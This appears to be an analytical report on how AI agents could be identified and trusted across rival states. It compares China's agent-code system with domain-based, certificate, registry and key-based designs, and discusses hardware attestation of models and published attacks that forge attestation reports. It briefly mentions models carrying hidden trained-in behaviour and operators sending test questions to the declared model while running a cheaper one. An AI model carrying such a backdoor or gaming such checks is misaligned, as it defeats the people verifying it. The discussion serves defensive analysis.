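- a check code.

The instance number would distinguish copies of the same agent. If the shipping company runs 40 copies of its port agent, their codes could differ only in the instance number and the check code. A port could then block one faulty copy or all 40. That works only if somebody registers each copy, which is unlikely when an agent starts its own helpers that run for a few seconds. The ministry promises one code for each agent but doesn't explain whether a copy counts as a new agent.

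Each code includes its registration centre, which could help stop a foreign issuer from certifying any name it likes, as web CAs generally can. The port could accept a Chinese centre's credentials only for codes that carry that centre's number. A dishonest centre could still invent Chinese companies, but it couldn't vouch for an agent registered with the port's own government. Liu and colleagues don't require this check.

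The check would depend on each centre having a different number. Liu and colleagues define the code as globally unique, but they make each issuer responsible for uniqueness only "within its scope". They also request no action from the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which coordinates many of the internet's shared numbers. Two hostile states could therefore give their centres the same number. To prevent this, somebody would have to keep a list of centres that both states accept.

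### Separate domains and lists of trusted peers

Liu and colleagues propose many "autonomous domains" existing side by side rather than one worldwide authority. A service provider runs each domain, which has its own registration, credentials and directory. Each is a whole system, unlike the five domains above, which divide up the work inside one such system. China and a rival state could each run several.

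The domain trust management function keeps a list of the other domains that a domain trusts. The list limits which foreign agents the domain's agents can discover and which outside services its services may contact. It resembles a root store, except that the domain's operator chooses the entries for every agent in the domain. If the operator of the Shanghai company's domain removes a foreign port's domain from the list, the company's agent may no longer find the port, even if the company still trusts it.

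The component and discovery across domains are both optional, so a domain could follow the draft completely and have no foreign peers. Liu and colleagues don't specify what a domain must prove to get onto another domain's list, or how a verification service would obtain a foreign issuer's keys. They leave security in a system with several providers to "other proposals".

A July draft adds some detail but divides the work differently. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suites Architecture*, include authors from China Telecom, Huawei and Tsinghua University as well as Jun Liu, the lead author of the January draft. The three designs compare as follows:

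| | National series, as the ministry explains it | January draft | July draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allocates the code | Registration service provider | Identity management function | Agent gateway |
| Who issues the credential | The same provider | Credential management function, which another organisation may run | Agent management centre |
| How many issuers | Number not given | At least one in each domain | One or more centres, each responsible for some of the agents |
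| Links to other systems | Not explained | Optional, with a list of trusted domains | Gateways share summaries of what their agents can do |

In the July draft, the management centre also determines what an agent has permission to do. This is a subtler power than revocation, since the issuer could leave the shipping company's agent with a valid identity but withdraw its permission to make payments. A foreign port would want to know whether the company or the centre had set the permissions.

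### What a mandatory code would mean for foreign agents

SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows Chinese standards. Such a requirement would be enforceable under China's Standardization Law, which forbids companies to sell, import or provide products and services that fail a mandatory standard. Officials haven't defined what counts as operating in China, so it's unclear which agents the requirement would cover.

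A European shipping line that runs an agent from its Shanghai office would almost certainly need a code. It is less clear whether it would need one for an agent that runs in Rotterdam and only contacts a Chinese port's booking system. China could apply the approach it uses for websites, which requires sites hosted on the mainland to file with the authorities but not sites hosted abroad, although China can block those. A similar rule for agents would exempt the one in Rotterdam.

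The exemption might not help much. Under the national series, both agents must authenticate before any interaction. A Chinese port that follows it would turn away an agent whose credential it doesn't recognise, and the ministry describes no way to recognise foreign ones. The shipping line would then need a Chinese code to do business, even if the law didn't require one. It isn't clear that a foreign company can get a code without a Chinese subsidiary. If it can, it would depend on an issuer that answers to the Chinese government.

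China also wants other countries to adopt the system. CCTV reported that an English translation was already public, that Russian and Arabic versions would follow, and that promotion abroad would include work with the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN. SESEC expects China to propose its agent protocols to international standards bodies. A country that adopts the format but runs its own registration centres would gain compatible software without trusting Chinese issuers. If it used Chinese centres instead, they could cut off its companies' agents.

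### The Chinese case for the system

Zhu mainly argues that the world has no agreed way to manage agent identities, so China is filling a gap. This is fair, since the IETF hasn't settled the question either. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology acknowledges two widely used American protocols, Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools. The ministry argues that neither has produced a consensus or fully meets the industry's needs. Liu and colleagues similarly called the existing protocols fragmented in 2025. A Chinese national system gives other countries a concrete proposal to accept or reject, though it doesn't create an international consensus either.

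Officials also point out that agents from different vendors often can't work together, which makes connecting them expensive. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which led the drafting, expects common descriptions and discovery methods to help small companies take part. That seems plausible, but it is an argument for Parts 4 to 7 rather than for identity codes, since two agents can use the same message format without a number from a central registry.

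Traceability is the better argument for the code itself. If an agent damages a system or breaks a contract, the code should lead to an account and then to an operator. Officials apparently care most about traceability, since the identity code is the part they have said they will make mandatory. A port also has good reason to want the code. If it accepts only registered agents, it can at least turn the others away, even though a criminal won't register an agent honestly.

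### Central allocation, suspension and tracking

According to the ministry, the same provider verifies an agent, allocates its code and issues its credential. This is convenient for the applicant, but an intruder or a dishonest employee at one provider could issue a valid code and credential to a fake agent. Liu and colleagues allow different organisations to do these jobs, and an independent third party to check credentials. The third party's independence would depend on who licenses it.

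If the shipping company suspects that someone has stolen its agent's key, the provider has a legitimate reason to suspend the registration while it investigates, and it can restore the same code afterwards. The web's shared rules don't let CAs suspend website certificates, only revoke them permanently. But a provider can also use suspension to hurt a company. An agent that loses its identity for two days may miss a loading slot, and the provider can call the interruption a routine review. The ministry hasn't explained what would justify a suspension, whether the operator gets notice, or where it can appeal.

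A suspended agent would have few ways around the suspension, because every partner that follows the series has to authenticate it first. It could switch issuers, as Russian websites did, only if a second provider could register it without the first one's consent. The January draft also lets the directory's operator remove an agent's description, which would leave the agent with a valid credential but stop new customers from finding it.

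A permanent code makes an agent easier to track across services. Under the January draft, an agent that meets an unfamiliar agent sends that agent's identity and credential to a verification service. The service's operator can therefore see which agents deal with each other, and when. Agents also export activity logs if monitoring "is required", for purposes that include auditing and governance. Liu and colleagues recommend privacy controls for the logs but don't specify who may require monitoring or how long anyone may keep the logs. Chinese officials are preparing separate standards on agent auditing, which may fill some of these gaps.

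None of this is evidence that the Chinese government is collecting such records, and a company that runs its own login service can see much of the same information. But a provider that serves a whole industry could see dealings between competitors, and the government could order it to hand over its records.

A foreign port could avoid reporting its customers to a Chinese verification service by checking the credential's signature itself. It would need the provider's public key and a recent list of revoked and suspended credentials. In its account, the ministry doesn't say whether providers will publish either.

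## Agent identity based on domain names, commercial certificates or a global registry

China's agent codes come from registration bodies inside a national system. Proposals elsewhere mostly build on things already used across borders, such as domain names, certificate companies and security chips. Some developers want each agent to create its own identifier, without an issuer. The port could check a signature under any of these designs, but the design would determine which people it relied on and which governments could give those people orders.

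### Who proposes what, and with what authority

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out how it would work. Courtney is at GoDaddy, an American company that sells domain names and certificates.

*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) instead adds details about the agent to an ordinary certificate, which any CA could issue. X.509 is the usual certificate format. The American CA DigiCert already sells a similar credential, the AI Agent Passport, which it announced in a press release on 30 April (DigiCert, 2026).

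*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a single global registry that would give each agent a permanent identifier, tied where possible to a physical security device.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, has published a format for decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which people or software can create for themselves. The Agent Network Protocol, an open-source project, uses DIDs to identify agents.

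The ANS, Sharif and Drake documents are individual Internet-Drafts and, like the Beijing university's draft, have no official standing. Each expires after six months unless someone renews it, and the April version of the ANS draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026. Sharif's draft lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, but this is only the author's aim. The profile also uses a number that IANA assigned to Sharif's company in July, and any organisation can get such a number by asking. The W3C's standard for DIDs is finished, but it covers only their format, not whom to trust.

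Official American work on agent identity is less advanced than China's. NIST's concept paper on the subject sets no requirements. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* lists NIST's cybersecurity centre among the standards behind the Passport, but that isn't evidence that NIST has approved the product.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Parecki, 2026), written by staff at OpenAI and the login company Okta, applies existing login and software identity standards to agents and defines no new protocol. That may be enough inside one company or between partners. It presumably doesn't solve the port's problem, since existing standards don't specify which foreign issuers the port should accept.

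### Registering a domain name

Suppose the shipping company wants to register its port agent with ANS.

1. The company picks a domain name, such as ports.shipper.example, and a version number for the agent. It sends both to a registration authority, along with a request for a certificate.
2. The registration authority asks the company to publish a random value in the domain's records or on its website, which only someone who controls the domain can do.
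3. A public CA, of the kind browsers trust, signs a server certificate for the domain name. A private CA signs an identity certificate for the name and version together. The web's shared rules don't let public CAs sign names in that combined form.
4. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log.
5. The company adds records to its domain that point to the log entry and contain fingerprints (short digests) of its certificates.

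When the agent contacts the port, it presents its identity certificate, which the port checks against the private CA's root. The port's trust anchor is therefore a new private root, not the web's existing list. At first, the ANS software kit would install the root of a single registration authority. Later it would download the roots of all compliant authorities from a "Federation Registry". Whoever runs that registry would have much the same power over agents as Google and Mozilla have over websites. Courtney and colleagues leave its governance to future work.

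The company has to register again every time it changes the agent's code. The registrations show which version the company declared and when, but not which version is running.

The basic check is also too weak to stop the fraud that Courtney and colleagues use to explain why agents need ANS. In their example, a payment agent must decide whether to send $50,000 to an agent that claims to belong to a supplier. The impostor has registered a look-alike domain and holds a valid certificate for it. Because the impostor controls that domain, it could pass the ANS check. A company can add a certificate that names its organisation, or a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for a company), but both are optional. The port would need to require one of them or already know the right domain.

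### Buying a certificate

Sharif asks the issuer to check more. The CA must verify that an authorised platform, the service that manages the agent, made the request on behalf of the named owner, and that the owner controls the domain in the agent's name. It should also verify the owner's legal identity, using procedures that CAs already have for companies.

The certificate then lists the agent's permissions and gives it a trust level:

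| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| 0, Unknown | Read and monitor |
| 1, Registered | Search, summarise and send alerts |
| 2, Verified | Change data, send messages and call other services |
| 3, Trusted | Pay, transfer money and approve purchases |
| 4, Critical | Delete data, deploy software and make large payments, with a person's approval each time |

None of the checks a CA must make covers the trust level, even though a level 3 certificate appears to vouch that an agent is fit to handle money. The CA only has to check that the permissions are in the right format. The level seems to depend mostly on what the platform requests. Sharif warns that an attacker who broke into a platform could obtain inflated levels, and suggests that CAs watch for sudden jumps in requests for levels 3 and 4.

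The levels also wouldn't apply across a hostile border by default, because Sharif forbids a relying party to accept a foreign organisation's claims about levels or permissions unless somebody has explicitly set that up. The port could use the shipping company's certificate to identify the agent, but it would have to decide for itself whether to accept the agent's payment instructions.

Verification for level 2 may include sanctions screening, and an agent at level 3 should screen the other party before paying. Sharif doesn't specify whose sanctions list to use. A company can be on the American list and in good standing at home, so two honest CAs in different blocs could give its agent different levels.

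DigiCert's Passport similarly lists the systems an agent may use, what it may do there, how sensitive the data may be, which organisation owns the agent, and the name of a person accountable for it. DigiCert's overview does not explain how the company verifies the organisation or the person. The name could help a port that needs to reach someone quickly, but it could also expose an employee to a hostile government if outside services can read it.

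DigiCert's *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) also describes a check that the domain owner controls. The owner publishes a record naming the CA that issues its agents' credentials, and the receiving service rejects credentials from any other CA. The web's existing record of permitted CAs relies on the CA to respect it, but the port would check this one itself. A foreign CA could still sign a false credential for the port's customs office, but any service that looked up the office's record would refuse it.

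### Registering a device

Drake's system resembles the market for domain names, in which many companies sell .com names from one central database. A governance authority sets policy and accredits the other organisations. One registry operator keeps the master database, and competing registrars enrol agents and issue their credentials.

The identifier is a string of 20 random consonants, designed to reveal nothing about the agent's country, issuer or age, whereas a Chinese code may include the number of its registration centre. The port would look up the identifier in the central registry, see which registrar currently serves the agent, and reject a credential from any other. This largely solves the web's problem that any CA can sign for any name. A dishonest registrar can still invent agents, but it can't vouch for an agent that another registrar serves.

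Enrolment tests the agent's key and, at the higher tiers, the device that holds it:

| Tier | Where the key is kept | Does each new identity need another physical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in the computer, certified by its maker | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token, certified by its maker | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected key or simulated chip | No |
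| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

A high tier is not evidence of good behaviour, and malware on the agent's computer could still use the chip to sign. The registry also doesn't record who operates the agent. Drake deliberately leaves contact details, permissions and reputation to other services. The port could recognise an agent that failed to pay last year, but it would need another source to find out whom to bill.

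### One device, one identity

Drake calls the device or key behind an identity its "anchor", which is different from a trust anchor. At the sovereign and portable tiers, each device can support only one identity and can't be reused for another, even after its agent shuts down. An identity may have several devices for backup. Someone who buys a used computer may find that its chip has already been used for another identity.

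The rule is meant to stop one operator from cheaply posing as thousands of independent agents. The rule is also Drake's reason for having only one registry, because the same chip could get an identity from each of two registries that didn't share their records.

The argument is correct but matters less for rival blocs than it might seem. With N devices and k separate registries, an operator can get at most kN identities. If a security token costs $50, a thousand identities cost $50,000 with one worldwide registry and $25,000 with two. That is still expensive compared with software keys, which cost almost nothing. At a port that accepts only its own bloc's registry, each device would still have at most one identity. Drake concedes in another context that the system depends on identities being costly and accountable, not on an exact ratio of identities to devices. A better reason for a single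 registry is that it would prevent an agent with a bad record in one bloc from starting again in the other with the same chip.

A shared registry also exposes each bloc to dishonest registrars in the other. The registrars check the hardware evidence, and the central database only compares the fingerprints they report. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could invent fingerprints and pass off software keys as hardware. It could also reserve a real device for a key that the device's owner doesn't control. Reservations are permanent, so the owner could never enrol that device. At the portable tier, the fingerprint depends only on the maker's code and the serial number, which may be easy to guess. A hostile state's registrar could use this to lock the other bloc's devices out of the registry. The governance authority could expel the registrar, but the devices would stay locked out.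 I expect separate registries to be safer for two blocs that distrust each other's registrars.

### Identifiers without an issuer

In the simplest kind of DID, did:key, the identifier is an encoding of the public key. The agent generates a key pair, writes out its identifier and signs a fresh challenge. The port can check the signature without contacting anyone, so no issuer can refuse the agent an identifier or take it away.

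This works because control of a key is the only claim an agent can prove without a third party. An agent can write "operated by a licensed shipping company" beside its identifier, but the signature proves only that the holder of the key wrote it. The port needs a company register or another third party to confirm the claim, and must then decide whether to trust that source. Courtney and colleagues treat a DID as an addition to a company's domain registration, not a replacement for it.

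A bare key can still help an agent build a record. The port could ask a new agent to pay in advance, then relax the terms after a year of good dealings with the same key. But an operator can generate a million such keys in an afternoon, so a new one deserves no trust. Nobody can revoke a did:key identifier, even if a thief copies the private key.

The Agent Network Protocol avoids some of these problems by using web addresses. Its identifiers look like did:wba:example.com:agent, and the relying party downloads the matching public key from example.com over an encrypted connection. The owner can therefore replace a lost or stolen key by publishing a new one there. Although the identifiers are called "decentralised", they still depend on the domain name and on the web's CAs, and anyone who takes over the domain can publish a different key.

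### Who can stop an agent?

Under ANS, the registration authority can revoke an agent's registration. It rechecks control of the domain at each renewal and each new version, and revokes the registration if the domain expires and the check keeps failing. If a different operator registers an agent on the same domain, the authority must revoke the earlier registration.

These rules make sense when a company sells its domain, but after a seizure they would help whoever seized it. The new holder could pass the domain check and impersonate the shipping company's agent by registering its own agent under the old name. The registration authority would then have to revoke the original. The public log would at least show that the operator had changed.

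Sharif's profile has two ways to stop an agent. The CA can revoke the agent's certificate, and the certificate may also contain the address of a kill switch. When the platform receives a signed request at that address, it must halt the agent at once and can't restart it under the same certificate. The kill switch is much faster than waiting for every relying party to notice a revocation, which matters if, for example, an agent is emptying its owner's bank account.

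The kill switch is riskier between hostile states. Sharif requires kill requests to be authenticated and signed, but doesn't specify who may send them. A government with authority over the platform could presumably insist on being allowed to. The platform must also treat an agent as revoked if the platform can't reach the kill switch. This protects against an attacker who disables the switch to keep a rogue agent running, but it lets anyone who can block the switch's address stop a legitimate agent without permission.

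Sharif also wants relying parties to check for revocation at every interaction. CAs should support stapling, where the agent's side fetches a recent signed status from the CA and passes it to the port, so the CA doesn't learn about each interaction.

DigiCert lets an agent's owner set conditions that automatically revoke the agent's Passport, and DigiCert's enforcement software can end sessions when those conditions are met. DigiCert sells this as a way for companies to control their own agents. A customer in a rival bloc would also have to consider what happens if DigiCert stops serving it.

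Drake takes the opposite approach and gives nobody the power to erase or reassign an identity. But agents prove their identity with short-lived tokens from their registrar, and Drake suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. A registrar can therefore disable an agent almost as quickly as a kill switch would by no longer issuing it tokens.

An agent can defend itself by moving to another registrar. It signs a request with its own key, and the registry transfers it without the old registrar's consent, unless the agent's owner had already turned on a lock that requires that consent. A Russian website whose CA dropped it in 2022 could switch issuers in a similar way, but the agent would also keep its identifier and history. This transfer process is still mostly a design. Drake, who is based in Australia, runs a beta registrar and a draft version of the central registry, which can create and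 check agent records but can't yet transfer them.

### Which governments can compel the issuer?

A domain name depends on a chain of organisations. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates the root of the domain name system, which lists top-level domains such as .com and .cn. A registry runs each top-level domain, and registrars sell names within it. A court can order a registry in its country to take a name away, even if the owner and the registrar are both abroad.

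The American company Verisign runs .com, so American courts have jurisdiction over every .com name. In June 2021 the US government seized 33 websites used by an Iranian media group, including presstv.com. Press TV carried on at its Iranian address, presstv.ir. The .ai domain, which many AI companies use, belongs to Anguilla, a British territory, but an American company runs its technical systems.

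A country-code domain offers more protection, because its registry is usually in that country. The remaining risk of foreign interference is at the DNS root, where the record is fairly encouraging. In 2016 an American appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism take Iran's .ir domain to satisfy their judgments, partly because doing so would harm the domain's other users. In March 2022 ICANN rejected Ukraine's request to remove .ru. The US government hadn't ordered the removal in either case, so they don't show how ICANN would respond to such an order.

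Country-code domains also limit the damage a hostile registry can do. CNNIC, whose root certificate Google removed in 2015, still runs .cn. It could hijack a .cn name, but not one under .nl or .de. Web CAs have no such limit, and neither does an ANS registration authority, which can ask its private CA to certify an agent under any domain. ANS also adds organisations that a government could compel. An American registration authority might refuse to serve a Chinese company even if the company's .cn name is safe from foreign seizure.

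A company's access to commercial certificates depends on the government of the certificate authority (CA). DigiCert, an American CA, stopped issuing certificates for Russian domains after the 2022 sanctions, so its foreign customers risk losing access. Sharif's profile would let a company choose a CA in its own country, and the sample certificate names a Korean CA for a Korean company. But the port would then have to accept that CA.

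Sharif's draft puts jurisdiction into the certificate, but only to limit where an agent may act. It defines six codes, for the EU, the UK, the United States, Latin America, Asia-Pacific, and the Middle East and Africa. Asia-Pacific would presumably group China, Taiwan and Japan together, and Canada and Switzerland fit none of the six, though more codes can be added. Software that recognises the codes must refuse a request when it can't determine the target's jurisdiction, but other software will ignore the limit.

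Drake is unusually frank in acknowledging that real organisations are not "immune to court orders, sanctions, physical seizure, network blocking, or other external compulsion". It argues that an order to remove a registrar's accreditation at least couldn't single out one agent, because it would affect all the registrar's agents, and that they could all move elsewhere.

That is true of an order against the registrar's accreditation, but a government could issue a narrower one. It could tell a registrar to stop issuing tokens to one company, and tell the registry operator not to process that company's transfer to another registrar. Every registrar depends on the same operator, so the company could not get tokens elsewhere. Drake proposes keeping protected copies of the database so that a successor elsewhere could take over. That would help if the operator failed or broke the rules, but the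 governance authority seems unlikely to replace an operator every time a court ruled against one company.

Drake also accepts that a relying party may prefer a registrar in its own country. This is sensible, but it fits badly with the rule that each identity has only one current registrar. An agent that trades in both blocs couldn't hold a credential for each. It would need a registrar that both sides accept, or a separate identity and device for each bloc. The worldwide registry would then contain two separate systems in practice.

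| Design | Whose word the port relies on | What enrolment checks | Who can stop the agent | Which governments have the most direct hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A registration authority and its private CA | Control of a domain | The registration authority, or whoever takes the domain | Those over the registration authority, the CAs and the domain's registry |
| Sharif's profile | Any CA the port accepts | The platform, the domain and usually the company | The CA or the platform | Those over the CA and the platform |
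| DigiCert's Passport | DigiCert | Not explained in its overview | The owner or DigiCert | The United States |
| Drake's registry | The registry operator and one registrar | A key, and a device at the higher tiers | The registrar, unless the agent can move | Those over the operator and the registrar |
| DID made from a key | Nobody | Nothing | Whoever runs the agent | The one over the agent's operator |
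| Agent Network Protocol | The domain system and web CAs | Control of a web address | Whoever controls the domain | Those over the domain's registry and the web host |

The port could combine parts of these designs. Most of the internet, including .cn and .ru, already shares one domain root, which ICANN signs with a key that software can use as a trust anchor. If the shipping company publishes its agent's certificate fingerprint in signed records under its own country's domain, the port can verify that the key belongs to the name without accepting a CA from the other bloc. Courtney and colleagues define such a record, but in the connection they describe, the port checks only the private CA's signature.

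This would show only whether the key belongs to whoever controls the domain. The company's own government could still order its registry to change the records. Many domains don't sign their records, and Russia has built a national domain system that could operate separately from the shared root. The port would also need someone to confirm which company owns the domain, but it would start from a trust anchor that both blocs already use.

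## Certifying which model and software an agent runs

The port can use a signed record under the shipping company's own domain to check whose agent is calling, but not which model the agent runs. The port may care about the model because it has tested one version and trusts that version to release containers, or because its government has banned another.

An operator's name is much easier to check than the model its agent runs. Company registers record names, and a company has good reason to complain if someone else uses its name, but no register records which model a company is running at a given time. The port sees only the agent's messages, and two quite different models can write the same booking request. The operator knows which model it runs but may gain by lying. It could promise an expensive, well-tested model and run a cheap one, turn off a safety filter that slows the agent down,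 or hide its use of a model that the port's government dislikes.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identifier and a correctly issued credential while running a compromised model. Some schemes put a hash (a short fingerprint) of the model in the credential. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, criticise one such scheme because nothing compares the hash with the model while the agent runs, which leaves the hash as "inert metadata". Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, finds a similar weakness in signed logs of an agent's actions. The software that writes the log is the same software the port has doubts about.

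### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, a chip reports which software a computer has loaded, in a form that the computer's owner can't easily fake. The port's check would go like this:

1. In the factory, the chip's maker gives each chip a secret, from which the chip derives a private key. The maker signs a certificate for the matching public key, and the certificate chains up to the maker's root.
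2. When the shipping company's computer starts, each layer of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash of the code or file. The layers run from the built-in firmware through the operating system to the agent program, and to the model file if the operator has set that up.
3. The port sends a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the random number. The report should also contain a hash of the agent's message or connection key, which ties it to this conversation.
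5. The port checks the signature up to the maker's root. It then compares the measurements with reference values that the software's developers have published.

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's general description of such systems, that the maker usually vouches for the first layer because no earlier layer can measure it. They also allow a separate verifier to do step 5. The port then needs only the verifier's key, but the verifier still needs the chip makers' roots.

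The oldest widely used hardware for this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most business computers. It keeps measurements in registers that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Malicious software that loads late can't restore the value that an honest start would have produced.

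Sokolov tried this with an agent's record and a simulated TPM. The checking program accepted a good report, flagged one in which the model's measurement had changed, and rejected an old report sent again. It also rejected a false record of the agent's action attached to a genuine report. The test shows that the protocol works as designed. However, it used a made-up digest instead of a real model file, and a simulated chip can't show how well a real one resists attack.

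A TPM doesn't stop the computer's administrator from interfering with the agent after it has loaded. Confidential processors are designed to prevent this. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX run a virtual machine (a computer simulated inside another) in encrypted memory, which the host computer's software isn't supposed to read or change. The processor then signs a report on what the virtual machine contained when it started.

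AMD also ties the signing key to the version of the chip's firmware. In simplified form, if the chip's root secret is s, the secret for version v is s hashed 255 − v times. Someone who has the secret for version 20 can hash it once more to get the secret for version 19, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 21. When AMD fixes a flaw, it raises the version number, so an attacker who broke the old firmware can't sign as the new version. This works only as long as s stays secret.

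Large models run mainly on GPUs, and NVIDIA makes most of those. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a check of its hardware covers, including the driver, the firmware, whether debugging is on, and whether the certificates are valid and belong to NVIDIA. None of the claims concerns the AI model. Intel explains that the confidential processor must establish trust in the GPU and manage the data passing between them, so the port needs evidence from both chips.

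*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that combines these pieces. Omega measures the platform, the agent's code, the models, any adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour), the user's input and the result. To save time, it measures only what is new since the last report. The port could learn a lot from such a report if the shipping company were willing to run its agent this way.

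### What a model signature adds

The port also needs to know what the model's measurement should be. A developer can provide this by signing the model, which means hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. A copy that matches the list has not changed since the developer signed it.

A signature alone doesn't show that anybody is running the model. The shipping company could keep a genuine copy on a disk and run something else. Attestation shows that the signed model is running if the hash in the chip's report matches the hash the developer signed.

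Any change to the file breaks the match, even one made for good reasons. Companies often fine-tune a model on their own data or compress it to run faster, and either change produces a new hash. The shipping company would then have to sign the altered model itself, so the port would again have to rely on the operator.

The port also needs a reliable copy of the developer's key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets a developer log in through a provider such as Google or GitHub and issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The trust anchors are then Sigstore's root and the login provider, so a Chinese developer using Sigstore may depend on an American company to confirm its identity. Otsuka and colleagues describe Sigstore and SLSA, a set of graded standards for software supply chains, as ways to record how a developer trained and fine-tuned a model. The reliability of these records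 depends on the people and systems that produce them.

### What a correct measurement leaves out

A matching hash identifies a file but contains no information about how the model behaves. If the port has tested that exact file, it can apply the results of those tests. A developer could have trained a hidden behaviour into the model before signing it, and every check above would still pass.

New instructions or tools can also turn the same model into a very different agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tries to cover these too. In its simulation, the system compares the model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with recorded values before the agent runs. It does this once, when a request enters the network, and doesn't recheck the agents the request reaches later. The comparisons also run in ordinary software, without a signed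 report from a chip.

That check suits a company monitoring its own agents, because the company knows what the prompt should be. The port doesn't know, and the shipping company may not want to show it the prompt, which could contain the highest price the agent may pay. A hash taken at the start also can't cover what the agent reads afterwards.

Many agents use a model that runs on another company's hardware. The shipping company's computer may run only a small program that sends requests to a service such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Attestation of that computer would show which program it runs and perhaps which address it contacts. To verify the model, the port would need a second report from the model company, tied to the same request. Meta already uses attestation for its Private Processing system, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp users, but customers of most model services have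 to trust that the service runs the model it advertises.

Two other methods avoid special hardware. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour over time with the recorded performance of its declared model. This might catch a crude swap to another model, but an operator that recognises test questions could send them to the declared model and everything else to a cheaper one. Researchers are also developing cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output. These would remove the chip maker from the chain of trust, which makes them attractive between rival blocs. But producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so attestation is still the practical choice for large models.

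### Forged reports since September 2025

WireTap, an attack disclosed on 30 September 2025, used equipment costing under $1,000 to obtain a signing key from an Intel processor in less than 45 minutes. Intel's own verification software then accepted forged attestation reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

A month later, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this line of research to newer hardware. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, again for under $1,000. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running unprotected programs, by presenting a report from a different computer. Intel indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

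In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged Intel TDX reports with a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install (*DDRop*). The device also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

All three attacks need physical access to the computer, which the chip makers don't promise to resist. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announces no plans for a fix. Their position is reasonable for the original purpose, protecting a customer's data inside a reputable company's data centre. The port, however, wants evidence about the shipping company, which may own the computer and can open the case at any time.

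Other attacks don't require opening the machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin extracted the root secret s from AMD's Milan processors using software alone. With s, an attacker can compute the secret for every firmware version and forge a valid report for any of them. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. A verifier can refuse all reports from that generation of chips, but this also excludes honest owners.

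*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, in which a malicious host can read and change protected memory or forge valid reports. The Hacker News covered it in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). TPMs have had problems too. In August, AMD warned in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* that flaws in widely shared TPM code could let an administrator obtain a certificate for a false attestation key, and it has released firmware updates for them.

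A client can also receive a genuine attestation report and still send its data to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection that uses attestation, so that the client checked an uncompromised machine but sent its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

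These are researchers' demonstrations, and nobody has publicly reported a forged attestation from an AI agent. Attestation still makes lying harder, since the shipping company would need a skilled attacker, not just a false entry in a form. But $1,000 of equipment won't deter anyone who wants to steal a container worth $50,000, and a state has far more to spend.

Chuang and colleagues note that some services now check where the hardware is, or accept only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. That would help the port, but somebody has to vouch for the building. If a cloud company does so, the port must trust that company as another authority, one that also has a home government.

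### Chip makers as trust anchors

Birkholz and colleagues write that a verifier expresses its trust in a manufacturer by storing the manufacturer's key as a trust anchor. In other words, a chip maker takes the place that a root CA has on the web. For the processors that run most AI agents, that maker is usually American:

| Evidence | Who holds the anchor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TPM report | The TPM's maker, such as Infineon (Germany), Nuvoton (Taiwan), AMD or Intel | Software loaded at start-up |
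| Confidential virtual machine | AMD or Intel (United States) | Chip firmware and what the machine contained at the start |
| GPU report | NVIDIA (United States) | The GPU, its driver and its settings |
| Chinese confidential virtual machine | Hygon (China) | Much the same as AMD's |
| Model signature | The developer, or a signing service and a login provider | The model file |

The port could keep an anchor from each bloc on its list, but it would gain little from the anchor of a bloc it considers hostile. A chip maker can sign a certificate for a key held in ordinary software, just as a CA can certify an impostor, and whoever holds that key can then report any measurement they like.

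AMD may be able to forge a report even more quietly. Its servers supply a certificate for whatever firmware version a chip runs, including versions that didn't exist when the chip left the factory. That suggests AMD keeps the chip's secret, or something derived from it, and could sign with the chip's own key. There is no public evidence that AMD or any other maker has forged a report, for a government or for itself. But an outsider would struggle to detect a forgery, since it would look the same as a real report.

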